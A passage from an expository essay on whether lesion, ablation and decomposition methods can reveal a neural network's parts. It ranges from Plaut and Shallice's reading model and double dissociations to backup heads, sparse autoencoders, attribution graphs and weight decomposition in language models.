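| 20% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| 70% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The first and last rows form a double dissociation that meets the stricter requirement, because each lesion leaves the network better at one kind of word than the other lesion does. The network uses the direct pathway and the clean-up loop for every word and has no separate modules for concrete and abstract words. Yet standard reasoning would infer such modules from this double dissociation, as McClelland and Lupyan point out in their *Commentary on Thomas*.

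The network relies on the direct pathway and the clean-up loop to different degrees for concrete and abstract words. A concrete word has many features, so it drives the clean-up units strongly, and the loop can repair errors caused by damage to the direct pathway. An abstract word leaves most clean-up units near the middle of their range, where they contribute little. It therefore depends more on the direct pathway, and the network can often still get it right without the loop. Plaut and Shallice confirmed this difference in the clean-up units by inspecting the intact network. They had also expected that abstract words, if they relied less on clean-up, would be better organized by meaning before the loop acted on them, but concrete words were better organized throughout.

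The kinds of error were also misleading. Lesions confined to the network's clean-up loop, which deals only with meaning, also produced purely visual errors, like reading "scandal" as "sandals", so such an error need not mean that the damage is where the brain processes letters. A single lesion also produced errors like reading "sympathy" as "orchestra", which psychologists had explained as two faults in a row, a visual slip to "symphony" followed by a slip of meaning. The damage left the network with a meaning close to, but not exactly, that of a similar-looking word, and the intact output network then turned it into the sounds of a word with a related meaning.

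The model is less secure as an explanation of the patients. CAV was the only known patient who read abstract words better than concrete ones, and he made almost no errors of meaning, which the model does not predict. This hardly matters for testing the inference from damage, because if the inference worked in general, it should have worked on the network.

### What Bechtel and van Orden made of such networks

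Van Orden and his colleagues, who preferred to treat the mind as an undivided whole, used networks of this kind to argue against dividing it on the basis of double dissociations. They argued that this method assumes that separate effects have separate causes, which is what it is supposed to show. They also complained that the search for pure cases, patients with only one deficit, could go on forever, because a critic can always find another impairment and ask for a purer case.

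Bechtel accepted that a double dissociation alone does not prove that two pathways are completely separate. But he thought van Orden had drawn the wrong conclusion from the networks. He replied that they can imitate the patients because their parts do different processing, so damage in different places causes different deficits. He was discussing a later reading network by Plaut and colleagues, but his reply fits the 1993 network well. Plaut and Shallice write that the direct pathway and the clean-up loop have different computational roles, and they acknowledge assuming that the two are anatomically separate. Someone who relied on the double dissociation would correctly infer that the network has two different parts but would be wrong about what they do.

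Plaut described the same network differently in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), as having "no separable components". Bullinaria thinks this disagreement is over the word "module" and suggests that modellers avoid it. That seems right about the network, whose wiring nobody disputes. The disagreement matters more for a brain, because the investigator has no wiring diagram. Someone who followed the standard inference would look for a part that handles abstract words, although no such part exists.

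Bechtel's reply also does not cover every case. In networks with one undivided layer between input and output, Bullinaria found that the items the network learned first were generally the last it lost. In one such network, some items followed a general rule and others were arbitrary, and some appeared in training 20 times as often as others. Frequent items survived damage better than rare ones, and regular items better than irregular ones. The order of loss was much the same whether the damage removed units, removed connections or shrank all the weights, so what survived depended on how thoroughly the network had learned each item. Bullinaria and Nick Chater had concluded in 1995 that damage to a fully distributed network could produce only single dissociations, but Bullinaria later qualified this. When frequency and regularity have opposing effects, damage spread over the whole network can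 produce a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones, and different locations cannot explain that result.

### Luck and small networks

Some apparent double dissociations occur only because the network is small. In a small network, a single unit's contribution to an output can exceed the total, because other units cancel most of it. Removing that unit then changes the output drastically, and which items are affected is largely a matter of chance. Bullinaria found many such contributions in a network with 30 intermediate units and very few in one with 100. The double dissociations they caused disappeared as the networks grew. He estimates that a modeller may need tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task strictly requires. Plaut and Shallice's layers of ten units are small by this standard, but their percentages average 50 random lesions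 of each kind, so a single unusual lesion cannot account for them.

Each patient, however, shows the effect of only one lesion. Plaut's 1995 paper found that lesions of equal size can have different effects, and warned about drawing conclusions from single patients. Juola and Plunkett make a similar point in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. Their network has a single route but still produces apparent double dissociations, which they attribute to the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose lesions impair two tasks equally on average, but the difference between the scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Out of 1,000 patients, about 23 will do better on the first task by more than 20 points, and about 23 will do better on the second by more than 20 points. If journals publish the striking cases, readers will see a double dissociation even though the system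 has no corresponding division. Investigators can check for this by reporting all the patients or, in a network, by repeating the lesion.

The inference can also fail in a system that does have modules. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis damaged a simple electrical system piece by piece. They argue that double dissociations in an arbitrary modular system typically will not reveal its modules. Chater later concluded that each piece of evidence from brain damage has to be judged on its merits alongside other evidence, because no general principle lets researchers infer cognitive structure from double dissociations.

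### Removing the transistors of a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a much larger engineered system in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in several early home computers, whose design was also used for Atari's games console. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still run.

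Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385, or 11 per cent, stopped only one game in some cases and two in others. A neuroscientist with similar data from a brain might report a "Donkey Kong transistor", and could pair it with a "Space Invaders transistor" to make a double dissociation.

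The chip's transistors are switches, and groups of them make circuits that add binary digits, store a number or decode an instruction. The games are programs stored outside the processor, and no transistor has the task of running Donkey Kong. A transistor can be necessary for just one of the games because that game happens to use an operation, or a combination of values, that the others don't use during the test. A fourth program might need the same transistor, or might fail without one of the 1,565 that seemed to do nothing. Jonas and Kording's results were all correct about causes, but they did not reveal the chip's design, because single transistors are too small to correspond to its working parts and its designers did not make "running Donkey Kong" one of its operations.

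One can object that a brain is not much like a chip, since many neurons can die without noticeable effect, whereas nearly half of these transistors were needed for every behaviour tested. Neuroscientists also rarely rely on lesions alone. A better choice of behaviours would have helped too. If the experimenters had run one short program that only adds and another that only moves numbers about, the transistors needed for the first but not the second would probably have included much of the adding circuit. But choosing those programs requires a good guess about the chip's operations, which are what the experiment was meant to reveal.

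### Backup heads and self-repair in language models

Researchers can run ablations on language models with software such as TransformerLens, which lets them remove or replace any internal activation while the model processes a sentence (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*).

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang and colleagues, is a well-known early study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is tiny by current standards. The researchers gave the model sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should continue with "Mary", and measured how far its score for "Mary" exceeded its score for "John". They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted these into seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated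 name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues then silenced all three name movers at once by replacing their output with its average over other sentences. The difference in scores fell by only about 5 per cent. Eight other heads, which the researchers called backup name movers, had contributed little before but now did much of the copying. Someone relying on ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter, although in the intact model they contribute more to the right answer than any other heads.

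Later researchers measured this compensation, now usually called self-repair, by comparing a head's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the head's own output adds to the score for the right answer. The total effect is how far the score falls when researchers remove the head and let the rest of the network respond. If a head adds 3 points but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, self-repair has made up the other 2.5.

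Thomas McGrath and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they removed a whole layer of attention heads from a seven-billion-weight language model, a later layer often partly compensated. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units, so practice at coping with missing parts cannot be the reason. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed single heads from several models and tested the models on ordinary text instead of specially written sentences. Self-repair occurred in every model family they tried, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between texts. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the score ended up higher than before the head was removed.

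Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup parts. A language model adds up the outputs of its layers and rescales the total to a standard size before reading off an answer. If the total has 6 units in the direction of the right answer and 8 in an unrelated direction, its length is 10, and rescaling it to length 1 turns the 6 units into 0.6. Removing a head that supplied 2 of those 6 units would lower this to 0.4 if the scale stayed the same. But the total is now only about 8.9 long, so the result is 0.45, and rescaling has repaired about a quarter of the loss. Rushing and Nanda identified rescaling as one source of self-repair and small groups of neurons as another.

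Ablation is therefore a poor measure of how important a part is in the intact network, and it can err in either direction. If two parts each suffice for a task, removing either one leaves performance unchanged, so both look useless. If the task needs both, the network fails when either is removed, and an investigator who adds up the losses will count the task twice. The backup heads also complicate the definition of a circuit. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines circuits as the minimal subgraphs of a network responsible for a given task. By that definition, the backup heads seem not to belong to the circuit until someone damages it.

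The result also depends on what replaces the removed activity. Setting a head's output to zero may give later layers a signal that never occurs in normal use, so some of the harm comes from the strange signal and not from the missing information. Replacing the output with an average avoids the most extreme values, and replacing it with the head's output on another sentence stays closer to normal use. Joseph Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that scores for how well a circuit accounts for a model's behaviour change considerably with such choices. Ablation results are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers replaced the missing activity in the same way.

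### Does finding a fact show where to change it?

One practical reason to locate a part is to change what it does. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues asked where a language model stores facts such as the city the Space Needle is in. Their method, causal tracing, is the reverse of ablation. They scrambled the model's representation of the words "Space Needle" so that it no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original activity one place at a time. Restoring it in certain middle layers, at the last word fragment of the name, often brought the answer back. By rewriting the weights in one of these layers, they could make the model name a different city.

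In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether a successful edit is evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layer where tracing gives the strongest result for that fact. Hase and colleagues found almost no such relation. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. Tracing helped slightly in one variant of the editing problem, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

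This can happen because information about the Space Needle passes through many layers on its way to the output, and a change at any of them can alter the answer. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited layer can control the answer, but not that the answer was stored there.

More recent work has both supported and narrowed the finding. Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model, works better when changes are confined to the weights that a localization method picks out. They concluded that no one set of weights has to change for unlearning to work. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025), Phillip Guo and colleagues found that the kind of localization matters. They compared editing components chosen by their effect on the output with editing the layers that look up a fact, which an analysis of how the model recalls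 facts had identified. Edits confined to the look-up layers held up better when the researchers rephrased the question, and further training was less likely to bring the old fact back.

Hase and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against the idea that a strong causal effect marks the best place to edit, but it does not show that knowledge of a mechanism is useless for editing. An account of what the layers do helped Guo and colleagues, and their test was harder than getting a new answer to one question.

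### From contribution to task

An ablation shows that a part made a causal difference to a particular behaviour, in a particular context, compared with whatever the experimenter put in its place. It doesn't by itself show what the part's task was, because many possible tasks are compatible with the same deficit. For example, removing the clean-up loop hurts concrete words whether the loop stored concrete meanings or corrected rough patterns that have many features. Sawant and Krejčí describe research on networks as following much the same cycle of guesses and revisions as biology. In that cycle, a wrong guess can pass an ablation test if it predicts the same deficit as the right one.

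The most useful additional tests are those for which the rival explanations predict different results. One could train the reading network on some abstract words with 18 features and some concrete words with five. Removing the loop should still hurt the concrete words more if it stores concrete meanings, but it should hurt the abstract words more if it corrects patterns with many features. Plaut and Shallice's explanation predicts the second result, but in their word set the concrete words were also the ones with more features.

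In a language model, researchers can replace a part's activity instead of deleting it. If an attention head copies a name to the output, and the correct answer is "Mary", giving the head the activity it had in a sentence about Anna should push the model towards "Anna". Removing a head that only supports the copying might also lower the score for "Mary", but there would be no reason to expect replacing its activity to favour "Anna". A shift towards "Anna" is therefore stronger evidence of copying than a lower score for "Mary", because the hypothesis predicts that specific change.

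Removing parts together can expose backups, as it did with the name movers. Keeping only the proposed parts tests whether they are sufficient. When Wang and colleagues kept their 26 heads and replaced the other heads' activity with averages, the model retained 87 per cent of the difference in scores between the two names. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes necessity from sufficiency. It also adds causal abstraction, in which researchers make corresponding changes in the network and in a simple model of the task, then check whether the two still agree.

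The description of a circuit may be wrong even if the circuit passes several of these tests. Jatin Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which both names occur twice. The procedure Wang and colleagues had described, finding the repeated name and choosing the other one, should fail on these sentences. The model still did well, using the same heads with some additional connections between them, so the account of what those heads were doing had to change.

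## The search for parts in trained neural networks

The attention heads, units and layers that builders design into a network are often poor parts for explaining how it works. Many units respond to several unrelated things, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call polysemanticity and count among the field's major obstacles. Many researchers have therefore stopped assuming that they know the parts, and instead train a program to search for better ones in the network's activations or weights.

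### More features than units

Most of this research looks for features, patterns of internal activity that encode some property of the input. One can treat a layer's activations as the coordinates of a point. A layer with two units then corresponds to a plane, and a feature to a direction in that plane. If every feature had its own unit, two units could represent only two features. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have units by using directions that are not all perpendicular.

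Take two units and three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, the network adds their activations. To read off a feature, it multiplies each unit's activation by the corresponding number for that feature, adds the two products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
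|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered perfectly. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active together. This is plausible for language, since any one sentence concerns very few of the things a model represents.

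Silencing the first unit would erase A and lower the readings for B and C to 0.75. Rotating all three directions by the same angle would change these effects, but the network would still do exactly the same job. The effects therefore don't show that the first unit is mainly for A, and looking at individual units won't reveal this network's parts.

Three directions in a plane interfere a lot, but in a space with more dimensions, many directions can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in a layer of 768 units typically overlap by only about 0.03, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

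Superposition usually gives a network a distributed representation, like that of the four-unit memory. If the hypothesis is right, such a network still has parts with separate meanings, although those parts are not located in single units.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find such directions. They run a language model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer. For each recorded set of activations, *x*, the autoencoder carries out two steps:

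1. It computes an activity for each of a large number of candidate features. These activities, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, are zero or positive.
2. It multiplies each activity by that feature's direction, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and adds the results. This gives a reconstruction, *x̂* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for computing the activities, to make the following total as small as possible on average:

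|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets its strength. Every direction has length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activities smaller.

Researchers call the finished list of directions a dictionary. To find out what an entry encodes, they read the passages in which it is most active. By mid-2024, researchers could do this for models with billions of weights, according to Barez and colleagues.

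The example with three features shows why the penalty can help. If a layer's activations were always A, B or C, a dictionary of those three directions would reconstruct each one with a total activity of 1. A dictionary of the two units' own axes would need a total activity of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 for B or C, so its penalty would be higher.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder reconstruct features too weakly, even when its dictionary is exactly right. For a feature of strength 1, (1 − *a*)² + λ*a* is smallest when the activity *a* is 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder reconstructs the feature at a strength of 0.9.

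### Evidence against a unique dictionary

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrower features often replace a broad one, which is known as feature splitting. For example, entries for particular breeds might replace an entry for dogs. A small calculation shows how this can happen even when the model doesn't represent the breeds separately.

Suppose a model represents every dog by a shared "dog" direction plus a small component at right angles to it, which points one way for spaniels and the opposite way for terriers. If the two breeds end up 20 degrees apart and λ is 0.2, three possible dictionaries give these totals:

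| Dictionary | Active features per dog | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction for dogs | 1 | 0.040 | 0.177 | 0.217 |
| One for dogs, and one for what is special to each breed | 2 | 0.020 | 0.192 | 0.212 |
| One for spaniels and one for terriers | 1 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.190 |

The second dictionary describes how the model works, but the last has the lowest total. The total also includes no penalty for extra entries, so training tends to use the additional entries in a larger dictionary.

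Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, observed feature splitting in transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input. They trained transcoders with about 4,000 and about 32,000 features on the same small language model. Transcoders of both sizes used nearly all their features, and a geometric check indicated that the larger ones had split the smaller ones' features instead of finding new ones. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that splitting is a problem only if one assumes a single true decomposition.

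Dictionaries also leave out a good deal of what the model does. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an autoencoder with 16 million features that other researchers trained on one layer of GPT-4. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced that layer's real activity, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a version trained with 10 per cent of the computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoder features to replace part of every layer except the first in an 18-layer model. The altered model's most likely next word fragment matched the original's on 50 per cent of their test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions.

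The missing activity may consist of features too rare for the dictionary to have learned, or it may not be made up of sparse features. Researchers can't tell which from the size of the error, and the penalty causes some error regardless.

Barez and colleagues list another failure, which is that the features change when researchers repeat the training from different random starting weights. One possible reason is that several dictionaries can do equally well. If a layer's activations were spread evenly around a circle, for instance, three directions 120 degrees apart would do equally well at any rotation, so two runs could produce dictionaries with no direction in common. The part worth finding in the model would be the circle, not any of the directions. An investigator who saw only that the runs disagreed might conclude that the layer had no structure.

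When a sparse autoencoder fails, the conclusion should usually be that it missed the network's parts or divided them badly. Success does not prove that the network has parts either, because a large enough dictionary could reconstruct all the data by holding a separate entry for every piece of text.

### Attribution graphs

Even a perfect dictionary would only list the parts. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for tracing how features affect each other. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

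The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature receives input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku had 30 million features. These features replace the units that process each word fragment separately, but not the attention heads, which carry information between word fragments. To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the real model and keep each head's attention pattern fixed.

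The effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. An attribution graph shows all these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so a program removes the least important. By default, the program keeps about a tenth of the features, and the graph then accounts for about 20 per cent less of the behaviour.

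Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The model might have memorized the answer or worked out the state first. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", as well as a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Such a specific change is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

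Some experiments on a graph test it less severely than others. The researchers hold activity fixed in the layers before the point where they intervene, so the results in those layers have to agree with the graph. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs were informative for roughly a quarter of the prompts tried. It describes its examples as a biased sample of successes, each capturing only a small fraction of what the model does. Neuronpedia, an online platform for this kind of research, reports that people from five organizations have replicated and extended the work. The replications make it less likely that the successes depend on one team's judgement, but they don't change how often the method succeeds.

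The other three-quarters of prompts are weak evidence that the model lacks parts, because the method is known to miss some steps. The graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to one word rather than another. If the model's main step on a prompt was choosing where to attend, the graph will omit it. Errors in the transcoder hide other steps.

Even a specific negative result is hard to interpret. In about half of the rhyming couplets Haiku wrote, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a possible rhyme word active before the line began, which suggests that the model had chosen the ending in advance. In the rest, they write, either the transcoder had no feature for the planned word or the model had not planned.

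### Splitting the weights

Activations are the results of a computation, and the weights are what carry it out. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore proposed decomposing the weights. Their method writes the whole set of weights as a sum of components, each of which can extend over many units and several layers. It trains the components to meet three criteria:

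- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: on any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little machinery as possible, which in practice means few directions and few layers.

The network with three features and two units has six weights, two for each feature. A natural decomposition has three components that add up to the original weights, each containing the two weights for one feature and zeros elsewhere. When only A is present, deleting the other two components does not change the output, because the network would have replaced the negative readings for B and C with zero anyway. The components for B and C each use both units, so a search through the units one by one would not find them.

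Braun and colleagues' method found components of this kind in a toy model of superposition, a network that computed more functions than it had units, and a network that spread each function over several layers. They already knew the correct components in all three cases, and the method recovered them with a small error. But it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced a more robust version that needed less compute, and tested it on slightly larger toy models.

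Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) were the first to decompose the weights of a full language model in this way. The model has four layers and 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. They divided its 24 main weight matrices into subcomponents, each of which responds to one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and on average only 205 of them mattered at any one position in a text.

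The method also uses a stricter minimality criterion. Removing any combination of the subcomponents it marks as unnecessary on an input, wholly or in part, must not change the model's output. During training, a program searches for the combinations whose removal disrupts the output most. Without this requirement, one could invent a separate component for every sentence in the data, mark it as the only one needed for that sentence, and reproduce the output perfectly without learning anything about the model.

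The same requirement should discourage splitting. If the method divided a general "dog" mechanism into one for spaniels and one for terriers, and marked only the first as necessary for a spaniel, leaving the second switched on would make the output far too strong. Across four runs, the maximum number of subcomponents allowed varied eightfold, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. These were counted slightly differently from the figure above.

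Some of the subcomponents also span several attention heads. Like many language models, this one has a head that attends mainly to the previous word fragment, and researchers usually treat such a head as the part responsible for that behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues found that two of these subcomponents together produced much of it. When they removed the pair's joint contribution, all the heads that had attended to recent words stopped doing so.

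However, the decomposition is far from complete. The table compares how well the model predicts text when different subcomponents are switched on. Lower error is better, and the last column gives the share of the original training computation needed to reach the same error.

| What is switched on | Prediction error | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
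| The necessary ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| The necessary ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

If the "unnecessary" subcomponents did nothing, the last three rows would be the same. Searching for harmful combinations made the two models' predictions diverge much more. The divergence, which would be zero if they agreed, was 0.8 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because a search can also exploit faint interference from mechanisms that hardly matter. They don't know how much robustness would be enough.

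The weight decomposition gave better predictions than transcoders for a given number of active parts when each method was trained in its usual way. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained all the methods towards the same goals, although the transcoders then did worse when judged by a goal they hadn't been trained for.

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses only some of its machinery on each input, and they say that it couldn't otherwise be separated into functional units. A failure of their method could therefore be more informative than a poor dictionary. If a method reliably found the parts of networks built to have them, but needed nearly every component on every input to a comparable language model, that would be evidence that the model lacked such parts. The toy networks tested so far are too small to support the comparison. The method did find a decomposition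 in which about 2 per cent of the subcomponents are necessary at a time, so the remaining error is what needs explaining.

### How many explanations fit equally well?

A method can also fail by finding too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets a given standard. They tested whether the usual standards in mechanistic interpretability are met by only one explanation, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

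Their main example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three units and one output. They trained it to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the inputs is true. They then searched in two ways.

In one search, researchers tested every subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that fitted the units' activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

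A single unit can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, so that its activation is 0 when both are false, 1 when only one is true and 2 when both are. If any activation above 0.5 counts as "true", the unit computes "or". If the threshold is 1.5 instead, it computes "and". Other units may rule out one of these readings, but often they don't.

In the other search, Méloux and colleagues started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network where its steps might occur. They altered a step in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, and counted a match only if both gave the same output every time. They tried only two of the 56 algorithms they counted for this function, and found 159 perfect matches to the network, including at least one for each algorithm.

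Larger networks had more competing interpretations. As the number of units per layer increased from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithm and network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had just one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

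These counts may exaggerate the disagreement. Saying that the unit above adds its inputs describes it completely, and the choice between "and" and "or" arises only if the description must use logic gates. Running a subnetwork by itself also shows only that it could do the job, not that the whole network relies on it. Some of the 85 circuits might fail a requirement like the one Bushnaq and colleagues impose, that leaving the other parts switched on must make no difference. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest that an explanation should have to account for what it leaves out. But their second search intervened on the whole network and also found many answers.

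These results show that a proposed set of parts can pass the usual tests even when other sets would pass too. They don't suggest that the networks have no parts. An exhaustive search that found nothing would show that no parts of the kind sought exist, but such a search is impossible for networks of any realistic size, because a layer of just 100 units has about 10³⁰ subsets.

### Choosing the shortest description

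If several decompositions fit, one could prefer the one that gives the shortest account of the network. The principle of minimum description length makes this precise by counting bits. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply it to explanations of networks:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

The first term measures how complex the explanation is, and the second measures how far it departs from the network. A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections, while a complete list of the weights needs none but is very long. Because researchers can inspect a network fully, Gauderis and colleagues recommend setting a limit on inaccuracy and then looking for the simplest explanation within it.

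The sparsity penalty ignores the size of the dictionary, a weakness that description length addresses. Naming one feature takes about 10 bits in a dictionary of 1,000 features and about 20 bits in a dictionary of a million. An account that uses five features from the large dictionary is therefore about as long as one that uses ten from the small dictionary, though it is twice as sparse. The large dictionary itself also takes far more bits to write out. An investigator who counted all these bits would have less reason to split a feature for dogs into separate features for each breed.

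Simplicity doesn't always settle the choice between explanations, because an explanation's length depends on the language used to write it. One can write "exclusive or" as "(*x* or *y*) and not (*x* and *y*)", which uses four gates, or as "(*x* and not *y*) or (*y* and not *x*)", which uses five. If "and not" counts as a single gate, each uses three. Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the reader's aims and abilities. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation.

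Researchers also have to decide whether to describe a network's weights or its computation. Braun and colleagues designed their three criteria to give a short description of the weights a network uses on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues now call this a stand-in for what they want, a short description of the computation, and say that nobody has a principled measure of how simple a component's computation is.

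A network without useful parts would presumably have no description much shorter than its list of weights. But no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object, so an investigator who finds only long descriptions can't rule out a shorter one.

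## Studies of organization in trained neural networks

Researchers can also study a network's organization without first finding its parts. They can start from the pattern of its connections, as Felleman and Van Essen did for the visual cortex, or from the states the whole network passes through. Bechtel would call this "looking around" and, when the network acts on an environment, also "looking up".

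### Do the connections form clusters?

A network's weights form a graph in which each unit is a node and each connection is an edge. The strength of an edge is the size of its weight, usually ignoring the sign. A clustering program sorts the units into groups so that most of the strong connections fall inside a group. A common score for the grouping is the normalized cut. For each group, the strength of the connections that leave it is divided by the total strength of connections at its units, counting internal ones twice because both ends are in the group. These fractions are then summed, and a low total means the groups are well separated.

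The four-unit memory can be divided into two pairs, with units 1 and 2 in one and units 3 and 4 in the other. When it stores only A and B, no connection runs between the pairs, so the score is 0. Storing C as well gives all six connections a strength of 1. Each pair then has four connections leading out and one inside, so the score is 4/6 + 4/6, or about 1.33. Every other way of dividing the units into two groups gives the same score.

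For larger networks, a clustering score means little without a comparison. Daniel Filan and colleagues, in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), found that trained networks were typically more clustered than randomly initialized ones. But training makes some weights much larger than others, and a graph with a few strong edges will have some clusters by chance. So they also compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled. The trained networks were often, but not always, more clustered than these copies.

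The score also depends on details that don't affect what the network does. For example, if a unit replaces negative totals with zero, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the graph but not the network's output. Superposition causes a different problem, because when two features share units, those units will be tied together even if the features never interact.

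More recent measurements suggest that ordinary training leaves networks fairly tangled. *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability* (Golechha et al., 2025) reports that the clusters in pre-trained models are highly enmeshed. Networks learned smaller circuits with less overlap when the training objective also rewarded separate clusters, so training can make networks more modular than they usually are.

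### Do clusters have tasks of their own?

A cluster of connected units in a neural network may be a working part, but its units may not share a task. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Shlomi Hod and colleagues tested whether damaging a cluster affected performance and whether its units responded to similar features of the input. Their method found clusters that did well on these tests, even when it used only the network's weights. This shows some specialization, though a group of units can be important and respond to similar inputs without performing a recognizable step in the computation.

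In the 1991 experiment by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto, separate networks competed and came to specialize in either identifying a pattern or locating it on a small grid. The better a network did on an example compared with the others, the more it learned from that example, and the more the network that chose between them favoured it for similar examples. A small early advantage could therefore grow into a specialty.

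The network without a middle layer was well suited to locating patterns, because one can work out a pattern's position by adding up evidence from individual squares. Identifying a pattern is harder, since the same square can belong to different patterns depending on where they are. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto noted that a task can usually be divided in many ways, and that a different system might divide it differently. They recommended using knowledge of the task to restrict what each network could learn.

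In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman found that structural modularity does not in general guarantee that modules specialize. They built networks from two densely connected halves with fewer connections between them. Each half received its own input, and the halves had to communicate to solve the task. The halves specialized only when the inputs were meaningfully separable, and specialization was more likely when the network had few resources. Specialization also changed during processing, so the result depended on when they measured it.

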